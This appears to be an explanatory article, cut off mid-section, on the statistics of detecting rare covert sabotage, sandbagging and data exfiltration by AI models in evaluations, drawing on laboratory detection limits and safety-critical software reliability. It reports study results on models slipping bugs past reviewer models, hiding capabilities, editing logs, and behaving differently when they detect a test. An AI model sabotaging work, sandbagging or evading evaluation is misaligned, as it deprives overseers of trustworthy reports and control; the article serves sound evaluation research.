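# The smallest rate of covert sabotage an AI evaluation can detect

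## What a detection limit is and what is being counted

Before releasing an AI model, developers usually run evaluations on it, which are sets of tasks that test what the model can do and whether it misbehaves. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts the typical evaluation at hundreds to thousands of queries, whereas deployed language models process billions a day.

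Suppose a model does something harmful in 1 of every 100,000 runs. A test of 1,000 runs has about a 1% chance of containing even one instance, so it would almost certainly give a clean result, meaning that nobody found an instance. That result would offer very little reassurance about a rate this low, and over 100 million uses the model would still do the harmful thing about 1,000 times.

In analytical chemistry, a detection limit is the smallest amount of a substance that a measurement will reliably reveal. For an AI evaluation, it is the lowest rate of a behaviour that the evaluation would probably reveal. To calculate it, an evaluator first has to decide what counts as one instance of the behaviour and how far to trust whoever does the counting.

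### Sabotage, sandbagging and exfiltration

Covert sabotage is work that a model deliberately spoils while making it look sound, such as a program with a subtle security hole. Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on its model Claude Opus 4.6 defines sabotage more broadly, as any case in which a model autonomously uses its access inside an organisation to exploit, manipulate or tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions, in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe. This definition includes harm that the model causes inadvertently.

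Sabotage isn't labeled, so someone has to read the work and judge it, and the count depends on how good that reader is. Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (2024) describes a game in which one model tried to slip consequential bugs past a second model that reviewed its code. The attacker succeeded about 10% of the time against Claude 3 Opus and about 1% against the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because the attacker was told to plant bugs, these figures measure how often it could get them past the reviewer, not how often a model would plant them unasked.

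Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) defines it as a model concealing its true capabilities, which could mislead developers and auditors about the harm it can do. A single wrong answer isn't evidence of sandbagging, because a model that doesn't know the right answer can give the same wrong one. The evidence is a score below what the model can achieve, so evaluators need to know what it can achieve. In the 2024 Anthropic study, the researchers knew this because they had trained the model to hide its abilities. Its performance on a dangerous-capability test fell to 36.1% of normal, and further safety training brought it back to 95.6%. An outside evaluator would have had only the low score, with no baseline to compare it to.

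There is a partial way around this on multiple-choice tests. Someone who guesses among four options gets about 25% right, so a score well below that implies that the person knows the right answers and is avoiding them. Neuropsychologists have used this principle for decades to catch patients who feign impairment. It carried over poorly in *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), where small language models told to underperform favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding correct answers. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) applies a statistical test to a whole series of scores to distinguish sandbagging from incompetence. With either method, the evaluator counts tests or series of tests, because individual answers provide so little evidence.

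Data exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of data out of the system that holds it. The data may be a customer's files or, in self-exfiltration, the model's own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). This is often the easiest of these behaviours to count, because sending a file across a network may leave a log entry that a program can search for. It may not leave one if, for example, the model can edit the logs or hides a secret in an ordinary-looking message.

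### Trials and rates

A trial is one independent opportunity for the behaviour to occur. It can be a single response, a task run made up of many responses, or a whole campaign of linked tasks. The choice of trial changes the rate. If a model sabotages 1 task run in 1,000 with a single bad response, and each run contains 50 responses, the same conduct has a rate of 1 in 1,000 per task run and 1 in 50,000 per response. Rates from different evaluations can be compared directly only if their trials are the same size.

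The rate, written *p*, is the probability that a trial contains the behaviour. It depends on several things besides the model, so, unlike the number of parameters, it is not a property of the model alone.

One is the mix of tasks. Jones and colleagues define the "elicitation probability" of a query as the probability that an output sampled in response to it shows the behaviour. They found that many queries have small but non-zero values, below 1%. When each trial is one response, the overall rate is the average of these probabilities over the task distribution, that is, over the queries in the proportions in which they occur:

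*p* = average over queries *x* of P(behaviour | *x*)

If 1 query in 1,000 is of a kind that sets off the behaviour 10% of the time, and no other query ever does, the overall rate is 1 in 10,000. If the test set leaves out that kind of query, the same model's rate in the test is zero. Anthropic raises a similar concern in its risk report. It considers its case against misalignment that appears only in a narrow set of situations "somewhat weaker" than its case against consistent bad goals, because the former depends more on which scenarios the testers chose.

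The measured rate also depends on the elicitation method, which is the prompts, tools, extra training or other means the evaluator uses to draw out the behaviour or ability. Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct demonstration of a test question restored full performance in every sandbagging model they studied. A sandbagging rate measured after that training would be far lower than one measured before it.

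The scoring rule decides what counts as an instance. Jones and colleagues used three proxies for how often models give out instructions for dangerous chemicals: the probability of one specific harmful sentence, the probability of a key word at the right point in that sentence, and the share of freely sampled answers that contain the key word anywhere. The second gives higher probabilities than the first for the same model and query. The third is closest to what they wanted to measure, but it requires many samples.

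A sabotage rate is specific to a combination of model, task distribution, elicitation method and scoring rule. Detection limits in chemistry are likewise specific to a measurement process. In *Nomenclature in evaluation of analytical methods including detection and quantification capabilities*, the international recommendations on the subject, Currie (1995) insisted that a detection limit can be specified only for a fully defined measurement process, including the algorithm that reduces the data.

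### Mistakes by the grader

The person or model that decides whether a transcript contains the behaviour is the grader, and graders make two kinds of mistake.

| | Trial contains the behaviour | Trial is innocent |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader flags it** | Caught: a share *s* of this column | False alarm: a share *f* of this column |
| **Grader passes it** | Missed: a share 1 − *s* | Correctly passed: a share 1 − *f* |

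Sensitivity, *s*, is the share of trials the grader flags among those that contain the behaviour. The false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share it flags among those that don't. Each rate is calculated within one group of trials, so neither depends directly on how common the behaviour is.

Taylor and colleagues, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, filled in such a table for whole models. A "red team" prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and gave the three benign ones odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to draw suspicion. A "blue team" then had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers without retraining any model. It caught one of the two and flagged all three benign models, so *s* was one half, *f* was 1, and three of the four accusations were wrong. The exercise shows that a grader can flag most models while its flags provide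 almost no information, since tossing a coin would probably have cleared at least one of the benign models. Five models are far too few to estimate either rate precisely, and the researchers offer no statistical guarantees.

### The three limits in a clinical laboratory

For a long time chemists used the phrase "detection limit" loosely. In a 1968 paper on measuring radioactivity, Currie applied eight published formulas for the limit to the same measurement, ten minutes of counting with a given detector and background. The results differed by a factor of nearly 1,000, according to *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination*, a short history of the paper from NIST, the US standards agency where Currie worked. Some formulas gave the smallest amount a method could detect, and others gave the smallest amount it could measure accurately, which is usually much larger. Currie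 replaced them with separate levels for deciding whether a reading shows a signal, for the weakest signal the method can reliably detect, and for the weakest signal it can measure accurately.

Clinical laboratories use the same scheme with their own terms. The current version is the guideline EP17-A2, *Evaluation of Detection Capability for Clinical Laboratory Measurement Procedures* (Pierson-Perry, 2012). The formulas below come from *Limit of Blank, Limit of Detection and Limit of Quantitation* (Armbruster and Pry, 2008).

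The laboratory begins with blanks, samples that contain none of the substance. Blanks still give readings, because instruments are noisy. The limit of blank is the highest reading they usually produce:

limit of blank = mean of blanks + 1.645 × SD of blanks

SD is the standard deviation, which measures how widely readings scatter. If the readings follow a bell curve, 95% of them fall below this line, and the other 5% are false alarms.

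Now take a sample that really does contain the substance, in an amount that puts its average reading exactly at the limit of blank. Half of its readings will fall below the line, and the laboratory will miss it half the time. The limit of detection therefore has to sit higher:

limit of detection = limit of blank + 1.645 × SD of a low-concentration sample

At that concentration 95% of readings clear the limit of blank.

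The limit of quantification is the lowest concentration that the laboratory can measure to an accuracy it has chosen in advance. It can equal the limit of detection but never lie below it. *Robust and sensitive ELISA detection of total and activated PRKN*, which covers tests for a human protein, sets the target at scatter under 10% of the measured value, while other researchers accept 20%.

For a worked example, take the tuberculosis test in *Development and preliminary evaluation toward a new tuberculosis treatment monitoring tool* (Akinaga, Takahashi and colleagues, 2024), which measures a component of the bacterium's cell wall in sputum, in picograms (trillionths of a gram) per millilitre. In 120 readings from blank sputum, the mean was 1.35 and the SD was 1.02, so the limit of blank is 1.35 + 1.645 × 1.02 = 3.03. Another 120 readings, from sputum with a little of the component added,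 had an SD of 2.21, so the limit of detection is 3.03 + 1.645 × 2.21 = 6.67. The limit of quantification is 7.44, where scatter fell to 20% of the reading.

*Verification of quantitative analytical methods in medical laboratories* (Abdel Ghafar and El-Masry, 2021) lists a common shortcut that skips the spiked samples and sets the limit at the mean of the blanks plus 3.3 times their SD. For the tuberculosis test, this gives 4.72, about 30% too low, because the spiked samples scattered twice as widely as the blanks. If samples at 4.72 scatter as widely as the spiked ones did, the laboratory would miss more than one in five of them. Armbruster and Pry repeat an old complaint that a limit based only on blanks "defines only the ability to measure nothing". The same complaint applies to an AI evaluation whose grader has never been tested on a known case of sabotage.

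When blank readings don't follow a bell curve, laboratories following the guideline rank them instead. In *Analytical performance of reagent for assaying tau protein in human plasma*, Yang, Chiu and colleagues (2017) ranked 60 blank readings from lowest to highest and took the midpoint between the 57th and 58th as their limit of blank. This method requires enough blanks but no assumption about how the readings are distributed.

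A laboratory compares a reading it already has with the limit of blank, but it uses the limit of detection before measuring, to judge whether the method is good enough for the purpose. Currie calls this planning role the most important use of the limit of detection. He also warns against taking "not detected" as proof that the substance is absent. A negative result does give an upper bound, which is the highest value still compatible with the result at a stated confidence, usually 95%.

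### From the laboratory to the evaluation

A laboratory reading corresponds to an entire evaluation, with all its trials, and the concentration corresponds to the rate.

| In the laboratory | In an AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| True concentration | True rate, *p* |
| Reading | Share of trials that the grader flags |
| Blank | Trials known or assumed to contain none of the behaviour |
| Spiked low-concentration sample | Positive control: a model or transcript with the behaviour put in on purpose |
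| Limit of blank | Highest flagged share that blanks usually produce, normally the 95th percentile |
| Limit of detection | Lowest true rate that exceeds the limit of blank with 95% probability |
| Limit of quantification | Lowest true rate that the evaluation can estimate to a stated relative accuracy |

The correspondence extends to the algebra. Currie writes a reading as the blank, plus a slope times the amount of substance, plus random error. In an evaluation, the grader flags a share *s* of the trials that contain the behaviour and a share *f* of those that don't, so

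expected share flagged = *f* + (*s* − *f*) × *p*

Here *f* corresponds to the blank and *s* − *f* to the slope. (Chemists call the slope "sensitivity", but the clinical meaning of that word is *s*.) In 10,000 task runs with a true sabotage rate of 1 in 1,000, a grader that catches 80% of real cases and has a false-alarm rate of 1% will raise about 108 flags, 8 of them correct. For a model that never sabotages, it would raise about 100. Unless someone can check each flag and throw out the mistaken ones, those 8 real cases are hard to tell from ordinary variation in the number of false alarms.

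The first weakness in the analogy with chemistry is the blank. A chemist can make a solution without the substance being measured, but nobody can certify that a language model never sabotages. Evaluators have to use substitutes, such as an older, weaker model that they trust, or transcripts that people have checked line by line. If the substitute contains some sabotage, evaluators will count correct flags as false alarms and set the limit of blank too high. If the substitute is too tidy, they will set the limit too low. The double negatives in the sandbagging game, for example, fooled graders in a way that plain, well-behaved models would not have. Currie calls neglecting the blank's size and variability the most serious pitfall in the procedure, because it can make a detection limit look far better than it is.

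Another difficulty is that evaluations count events. Sputum at 7 picograms per millilitre gives some reading every time, with a scatter that a bell curve describes fairly well. A model that sabotages 1 run in 100,000 gives a count of zero in nearly every test of ordinary size, and occasionally a count of one. The 1.645 formulas rely on a bell curve, so they don't work for such counts. *Classical and Bayesian statistical methods for low-level metrology* (2024) shows that Currie's standard threshold shrinks to zero as the background count approaches zero, which makes it too easy to exceed. Currie said that rigorous work with counts requires their actual distribution. *Ultra-trace analysis of U and Th in organic liquid scintillators* (2025), which measures traces of uranium and thorium in detector fluids, uses the bell-curve formula where the background is large enough and a more general one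 of Currie's where it isn't. The definitions of the three limits still apply to AI evaluations, but evaluators need different formulas to compute them.

Finally, a model, unlike sputum, might react to being tested. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier work in which frontier models behaved differently under evaluation. A model with evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use, could keep its rate of sabotage low during the test. The evaluator's limits, even if calculated correctly, would then apply only to the model's behavior in tests.

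## How many clean trials it takes to rule out a given rate

The simplest case has a perfect grader and independent trials, meaning that knowing the outcome of one trial doesn't help predict the next. In practice, graders miss some sabotage and prompts come in clusters of near-copies. Both problems usually raise the number of trials an evaluator needs, so the figures in this section are best treated as minimums.

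### The chance of a clean result

If a trial contains the behaviour with probability *p*, it is free of it with probability 1 − *p*. For *n* independent trials these probabilities multiply:

P(clean result) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A model that sabotages 1 task run in 1,000 will do so once, on average, in a test of 1,000 runs, but 37% of such tests will contain no sabotage.

To rule out a rate, the evaluator needs enough trials that a model with that rate would give a clean result only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives

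*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Rate to rule out | Clean trials needed, 95% confidence | Clean trials needed, 99% confidence | Chance that 1,000 trials come out clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 | 99% |

Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more trials, while ruling out a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many. A developer can easily run 299,572 trials if each is a short response, but probably not if each is a week-long campaign.

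These figures are also limits of detection. If the grader never raises a false alarm, the result for a blank is always zero, so the limit of blank is zero and a single event exceeds it. The limit of detection is then the rate that produces at least one event with 95% probability. For 2,995 trials, that rate is 1 in 1,000.

The same equation gives the upper bound after a clean result. For small rates, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularised this "rule of three" among doctors in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember the rule when they read of an operation with no complications so far, and recommended it for more than 30 patients.

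With fewer trials, the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), is better. For example, five clean red-team campaigns rule out only success rates above 45%, whereas the rule of three puts the limit at 60%. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, Browne suggests 3/(*n* + 1.7), which stays within about 1% of the exact answer for more than three trials.

Evaluators who look at prompts one at a time often have very few samples of each. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 81.7% of prompt-model combinations produced no failure in three samples. For each of those combinations, three clean samples rule out only failure rates above 63%.

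The 95% means that if the true rate were 3/*n* or higher, at most 5% of tests of *n* trials would come out clean. There isn't necessarily a 95% chance that the rate is below 3/*n*, because that chance also depends on what there was reason to believe about the rate before the test.

### When a few events turn up

In 1934, Clopper and Pearson published an exact method that works for any number of events. If the evaluator has seen *k* events, the upper bound is the highest rate at which a test would still have a 5% chance of producing *k* or fewer. The bound has a simple formula only when *k* is zero, but statistical software can compute it for any *k*. At low rates, the bound for a given *k* is close to a constant divided by the number of trials.

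| Events seen | Upper bound | Upper bound after 10,000 trials | Trials needed to rule out 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 1 in 3,300 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 1 in 2,100 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 1 in 1,600 | about 6,290 |
| 5 | 10.5/*n* | 1 in 950 | about 10,510 |
| 10 | 17.0/*n* | 1 in 590 | about 16,960 |

Many publications give a two-sided interval, which splits the 5% between a lower and an upper limit. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reports that the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 harmful prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for that rate, so the upper limit is about nine times the lower. The ratio is smaller when there are more events. In *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how language models adapt to a user's state, human raters found 13 safety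 failures in 360 cases, or 3.6%, with an interval of 1.94% to 6.10%.

The limit of quantification is far above the limit of detection because measuring a rate precisely takes more events than detecting it. The number of rare events in a test has a standard deviation of about the square root of its average, so a test needs about 25 events to bring the scatter down to 20% of the estimate, as some laboratories require, and about 100 to bring it down to 10%. An evaluation with 10,000 trials can detect a rate of 1 in 3,300, but it can measure only rates of 1 in 400 or higher with 20% scatter or less.

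### Detecting, bounding and comparing

Suppose a developer considers a 1% sabotage rate unacceptable, and the model's true rate is 0.5%. The number of trials the developer needs depends on what the test is supposed to show.

If a model sabotages 1% of the time, 299 trials have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. A clean result in all 299 therefore bounds the rate below 1% with 95% confidence. But a model with a rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of producing a clean result. A developer who wants a good chance of showing that such a model's rate is below 1% has to run more trials and allow for some sabotage events. With about 1,940 trials and up to 12 events allowed, the 95% upper bound stays below 1%, and a model with a rate of 0.5% passes about 82% of the time.

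Showing that a new model is safer than an old one is harder still, because both rates are uncertain. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%, with a one-sided 5% false-alarm rate, requires about 3,679 prompts for each model. A fall from 0.1% to 0.05% requires about 37,000 each. In Kaur's simulations, the chance of detecting the fall from 1% to 0.5% was 23% with AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, and 19% with HarmBench, which has 400.

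Large differences between small samples can arise by chance. In *PresenceBench*, one set-up produced 6 safety failures in 72 cases and the unmodified one produced 1 in 72. If the two set-ups were equally safe, a gap at least that large would still occur about 12% of the time. The paper treats the difference only as a hypothesis for later work.

### How far a clean result should move a belief

An upper bound doesn't tell a decision-maker how much more confident to be. Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, approaches this with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the same result is under two hypotheses. Under one, the model's rate is an unacceptable *p*. Under the other, it is a fraction *r* of that, usually one half. For a clean result the ratio is

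Λ = [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *rp*)]ⁿ

The posterior odds that the rate is unacceptable are the prior odds multiplied by Λ. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near zero is strong evidence of safety. The table gives the results for 520 clean trials, starting from even odds.

| Rates compared | Likelihood ratio | Chance, after the test, that the higher rate is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.073 | 7% |
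| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 44% |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.97 | 49% |

The result in the first line is substantial evidence, since the odds fall almost fourteenfold. The result in the last line is almost no evidence, because a model with either rate would nearly always pass.

The required ratio depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other. If a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times worse than delaying a safe one, and starts from even odds, the ratio has to reach 0.01. That takes 915 clean trials when the unacceptable rate is 1%, and 92,097 when it is 0.01%.

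Kaur turns this around to find the lowest rate at which a test of affordable size is informative. If *N*max is the largest number of trials anyone can afford and τ is the ratio they need, the boundary is about

*p*min = −ln(τ) / [*N*max × (1 − *r*)]

With 100,000 trials and a modest target of halving the odds, the boundary is a rate of 1 in 72,000. Kaur argues that for lower rates, evaluators should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for another kind of evidence.

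The boundary depends heavily on how much the odds must fall and on the alternative hypothesis. For the same 100,000 clean trials to reduce the odds a hundredfold, the rate has to be at least 1 in 11,000. If the alternative is a model that never shows the behaviour, instead of one that shows it half as often, the boundary for halving the odds drops to 1 in 144,000. Below the boundary the evidence weakens gradually, so at half the boundary rate a clean result is weak evidence but still reduces the odds by 29%.

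Kaur also claims, correctly, that a clean result can be stronger evidence than an observed failure. For 520 prompts, the two are equally strong evidence at a rate of about 1 in 750, and the clean result is stronger above that rate. But above about 1 in 375, a single failure in 520 prompts is itself evidence for the *lower* rate, because the higher rate predicts more failures. A clean result therefore outweighs a failure that favours the higher rate only between those two rates. A reproducible failure also shows that the model is capable of the behaviour, which no number of clean trials can rule out.

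Kaur presents the paper as a reply to people who consider safety benchmarks close to worthless, although the critics Kaur names make narrower points. By Kaur's account, Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that comparisons of attack success rates between systems are rarely valid, and Broomfield and colleagues show that safe behaviour often does not carry over to reworded versions of the same request. Kaur accepts both criticisms. They concern whether the test prompts represent a wider set of prompts, which increasing *n* cannot settle.

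So Kaur's defence works for behaviours that occur about 1% of the time on prompts like those in the test, because a few hundred clean trials are good evidence against them. Clean trials are much weaker evidence against rare sabotage. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, halving the odds takes 138,629 clean trials. For far lower rates, Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that even billions of samples might contain no example.

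A test needs fewer trials when its results differ more between safe and unsafe models. Kaur applies the same formula to red-team campaigns in which an expert adapts each attempt to the last, and counts each whole campaign as one trial. If a campaign has a 90% chance of success against an unsafe model and a 10% chance against a safe one, its failure lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. With fixed prompts, the same reduction would take about 4,400 clean trials if the rate is 0.1% for an unsafe model and 0.05% for a safe one. If the campaign has a 90% chance of success against either kind of model, its failure is no evidence either way. Readers therefore need to know the success rate against safe models as well as unsafe ones.

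### What passing guarantees whatever the rate

All of this requires someone to name a rate worth worrying about. There is also a guarantee that needs no such assumption. Suppose a developer releases a model only if *n* trials come out clean, and users then run it *N* times. If the rate is *p*, the average number of events in use is *Np*, but these events happen only if the model passed, which has probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The expected number of events that get past the test is therefore

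*Np* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A higher rate makes the first factor larger and the second smaller, so their product is greatest at a rate in between. Setting the derivative with respect to *p* to zero puts this worst case at *p* = 1/(*n* + 1), where the product is about *N*/(*en*), with *e* ≈ 2.718. For 10,000 trials and 100 million uses, that is about 3,700 events.

| True rate | Average events in 100 million uses | Chance of passing 10,000 trials | Expected events that get past the test |
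|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.0045% | 5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 37% | 3,679 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 90% | 905 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | 99% | 99 |

The limit of 3,700 events applies to an average over passing and failing, which counts a failed test as zero events. If a model passes despite a rate of 1 in 10,000, users should expect 10,000 events. The guarantee therefore describes the release policy rather than any model that has passed, and it is useful mainly for choosing the size of a test before seeing any results.

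Bishop and Bloomfield applied similar reasoning earlier to software in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*. They considered a program with a known number of faults, where programmers fix each fault as soon as it causes a failure. Faults that cause frequent failures rarely survive a long test, so those that remain usually cause few. After a test of length *t*, each fault therefore adds at most 1/(*et*) to the expected failure rate, however often it causes failures. In data from an experiment with 31 faults, most of the observed times to failure were at least as long as the bound predicted. The bound assumes that programmers can find and remove a fault after a single failure. If they need several attempts, the bound grows roughly in proportion to the number of attempts.

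An average like this offers little comfort when a single event would be a catastrophe. In *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, Bishop and Bloomfield extended their theory to the worst-case chance of surviving a further period. A similar calculation gives the highest possible chance that a model with a constant rate passes the test and then produces at least one event. If users run the model as many times as the testers did, that maximum is 25%. With 10,000 trials and 100 million uses, it is 99.9%.

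### Retests and long lists of behaviours

The bounds so far assume that the evaluator runs a single test, fixes its length in advance, and reports the result whatever it is. Looking at the results early doesn't weaken the bounds if one event is enough to fail the model, because looking early can't help it pass. But the bounds no longer hold if a model that fails gets another chance to pass.

Suppose an evaluator plans 2,995 trials to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000, sees one event, and extends the test to about 4,740 trials, which is enough to rule out that rate with one event. Each bound is correct by itself, but a model with a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. If the evaluator would also extend the test to about 6,290 trials and allow two events, the chance rises to 9.4%.

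Restarting from scratch is worse. If a developer repeats the whole test up to ten times and reports only a clean run, a model at the bound has a 40% chance of passing. Bringing that back to 5% takes about 77% more trials in each run. Allowing up to three attempts at a clean run of 10,000 trials also raises the worst-case expected number of events over 100 million uses from about 3,700 to about 8,000.

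Testing for many behaviours at once does not weaken the bound on their total rate, provided every test is clean. Suppose graders check 10,000 transcripts for 20 kinds of misconduct and find none. The rate of all 20 together is below 3/*n*, or 0.03%, at 95% confidence, because no transcript contained misconduct of any kind. Adding up 20 separate bounds of 3/*n* would give 60/*n*, or 0.6%, which is far too pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns of this effect in medicine, where combining several rule-of-three estimates makes the total more pessimistic than the stated 5%.

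If some of the 20 behaviours turn up and others don't, the bound for each absent behaviour has to be higher than 3/*n*. If all 20 had a true rate of 3/*n*, on average one of them would be absent by luck. To be 95% sure that every bound is right, the evaluator has to raise each one to 6/*n*, so ruling out a given rate takes twice as many trials. Comparisons between models need a similar correction. When *PresenceBench* corrected for its other safety comparisons, the 12% probability for its sixfold difference rose to 58%.

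### Starting from a prior belief

A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that most readers want, which is the chance that the rate is low given a clean result. In exchange it requires a prior, a statement of how likely each rate was before the test. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *n* clean trials, the probability that the next *m* will also be clean is

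(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

When *m* equals *n*, this probability is almost exactly one half. A model with 10,000 clean trials has only an even chance of getting through the next 10,000 without an event, and about a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through 100 million. The expected number of events in those 100 million uses is about 10,000. This is higher than the 3,700 derived earlier because the 3,700 also averages in the cases where the model fails the trials, while the 10,000 applies only to a model that has passed.

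A uniform prior implies a 50% chance that the model misbehaves in more than half of all trials, which is implausible for a commercial product. The Jeffreys prior, which statisticians also regard as uninformative, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1. It reduces the upper bound from 3.0/*n* to 1.9/*n* and raises the chance of another *n* clean trials from 50% to 71%. The choice of prior matters a good deal when the data contain no events, though it would hardly matter if they contained many. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends that analysts put what they know into the prior instead of trying to be conservative.

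That advice is sound as long as the knowledge is real. A strong prior can easily determine the result by itself, as engineers discovered when they tried to certify aircraft software.

### The same wall in safety-critical software

Aviation rules call for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked what it would take to show that a computer meets such a standard. They found that after a thousand hours without a failure, an observer with no prior knowledge should give a 50% chance to another thousand failure-free hours. To give the same chance to a billion failure-free hours, the observer would first have to see a billion hours without a failure.

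They then asked how strong a prior would make up for a short test. Suppose the software must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, and it has run for a thousand without failing. In their examples, the observer had to give the software a 46% to 50% chance of lasting a million hours before the test began, so the thousand hours of testing added almost nothing.

Butler and Finelli, at NASA, found the same problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated that if a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, one test machine would take more than a million years on average to produce a single failure, and 10,000 machines would take 114 years.

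One was to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. From data on six programs, they estimated that finding the last bug that had to be fixed would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini add that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to be confident it hasn't is to run the software for a long time again. An AI developer who retrains a model after a failed evaluation faces the same problem, because the earlier clean trials were run on the model before it was retrained.

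Another approach was to have three teams write the program separately and let the versions vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But to show that the failures are independent, engineers would have to test for joint failures directly, which takes as long as testing the whole system. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The same objection applies to multiplying the miss rates of two AI monitors to claim that almost nothing gets past both.

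Butler and Finelli concluded that industry must either accept less demanding requirements or give up on demonstrating reliability by experiment. The choice between design methods would then have to rest on extrapolation or on reasoning that experiments can't check.

Littlewood and Strigini argued that a good track record helps less than people assume. If a developer's last five products all met the standard, and nothing else is known, the chance that the sixth will is (5 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 86%. Mathematical proofs apply to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, which may not match the real thing. Combining such evidence with testing raises confidence somewhat, but in their view nowhere near enough to close a gap of several orders of magnitude. They suggested designing the larger system so that it doesn't depend on near-perfect software. British nuclear guidance at the time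 took this approach, and didn't let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands.

*Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes how this worked at the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain. The reactor's main safety software originally had to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant, which also had a simpler hardware backup, showed that once in 1,000 would be enough. The regulators accepted that the software met this lower requirement based on its development process and analysis of its code, and extensive testing later supported the claim.

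Bishop and colleagues also worked out how to use a partial belief without inventing a complete prior. Suppose an expert's only stated belief is 99% confidence that the software fails less than once in 2,000 demands (0.0005). Their method uses the prior that fits this belief and gives the highest probability of failure on the next demand. Before any testing, that prior puts the remaining 1% on software that always fails, so the expert has to assume a failure probability of just over 1%. This drops to 0.000573 after 50 clean demands and 0.000504 after 1,000.

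The improvement comes quickly because the test only has to rule out very high failure rates. Fifty clean demands hardly distinguish a rate of 0.0005 from a rate of 0.005, since software with the higher rate would pass all fifty 78% of the time. Most of the final confidence comes from the expert's original 99%. The method can never give a figure below 0.0005, because the worst-case prior places all of that 99% at exactly 0.0005.

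To reach a lower figure, the expert has to assign some probability to the software being perfect. If that probability is 90%, the figure after 1,000 clean demands drops to 0.000032. Bishop and colleagues consider such a belief reasonable for a very simple system whose designers have formally verified parts of it. The same belief would be hard to justify for a large language model.

Researchers have since applied the approach to self-driving cars. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) starts from statements such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) finds that high prior confidence could reduce the failure-free driving required to a feasible amount, so the result again depends heavily on the prior. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle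 Software* (2026) describes a different use of the method, which is to release the cars in stages, so that few people are exposed while there is little evidence and each clean stage supports the next.

About two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, stood by their conclusion but denied that they had set a fixed numerical limit. How low a rate anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the cost of testing it, and faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical. Large numbers of trials are also practical for language models, which can work through many short tasks in parallel. But Littlewood and Strigini argued that once many trials are practical, other doubts start to limit what can be shown, in particular whether the test set-up and whatever judges each result can be trusted.

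## False alarms and the lowest rate they leave visible

The trial counts above assume that every flag is correct. In practice, graders also flag some innocent work, such as an accidental bug that looks deliberate. A single flag therefore doesn't show that the model misbehaves, and the evaluator has to work out whether there are more flags than false alarms alone would produce.

### From a count of flags to a detection limit

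Suppose an evaluation has 10,000 task runs, its grader flags 0.5% of runs without sabotage (*f*) and 60% of sabotaged runs (*s*), and the evaluator knows both rates exactly.

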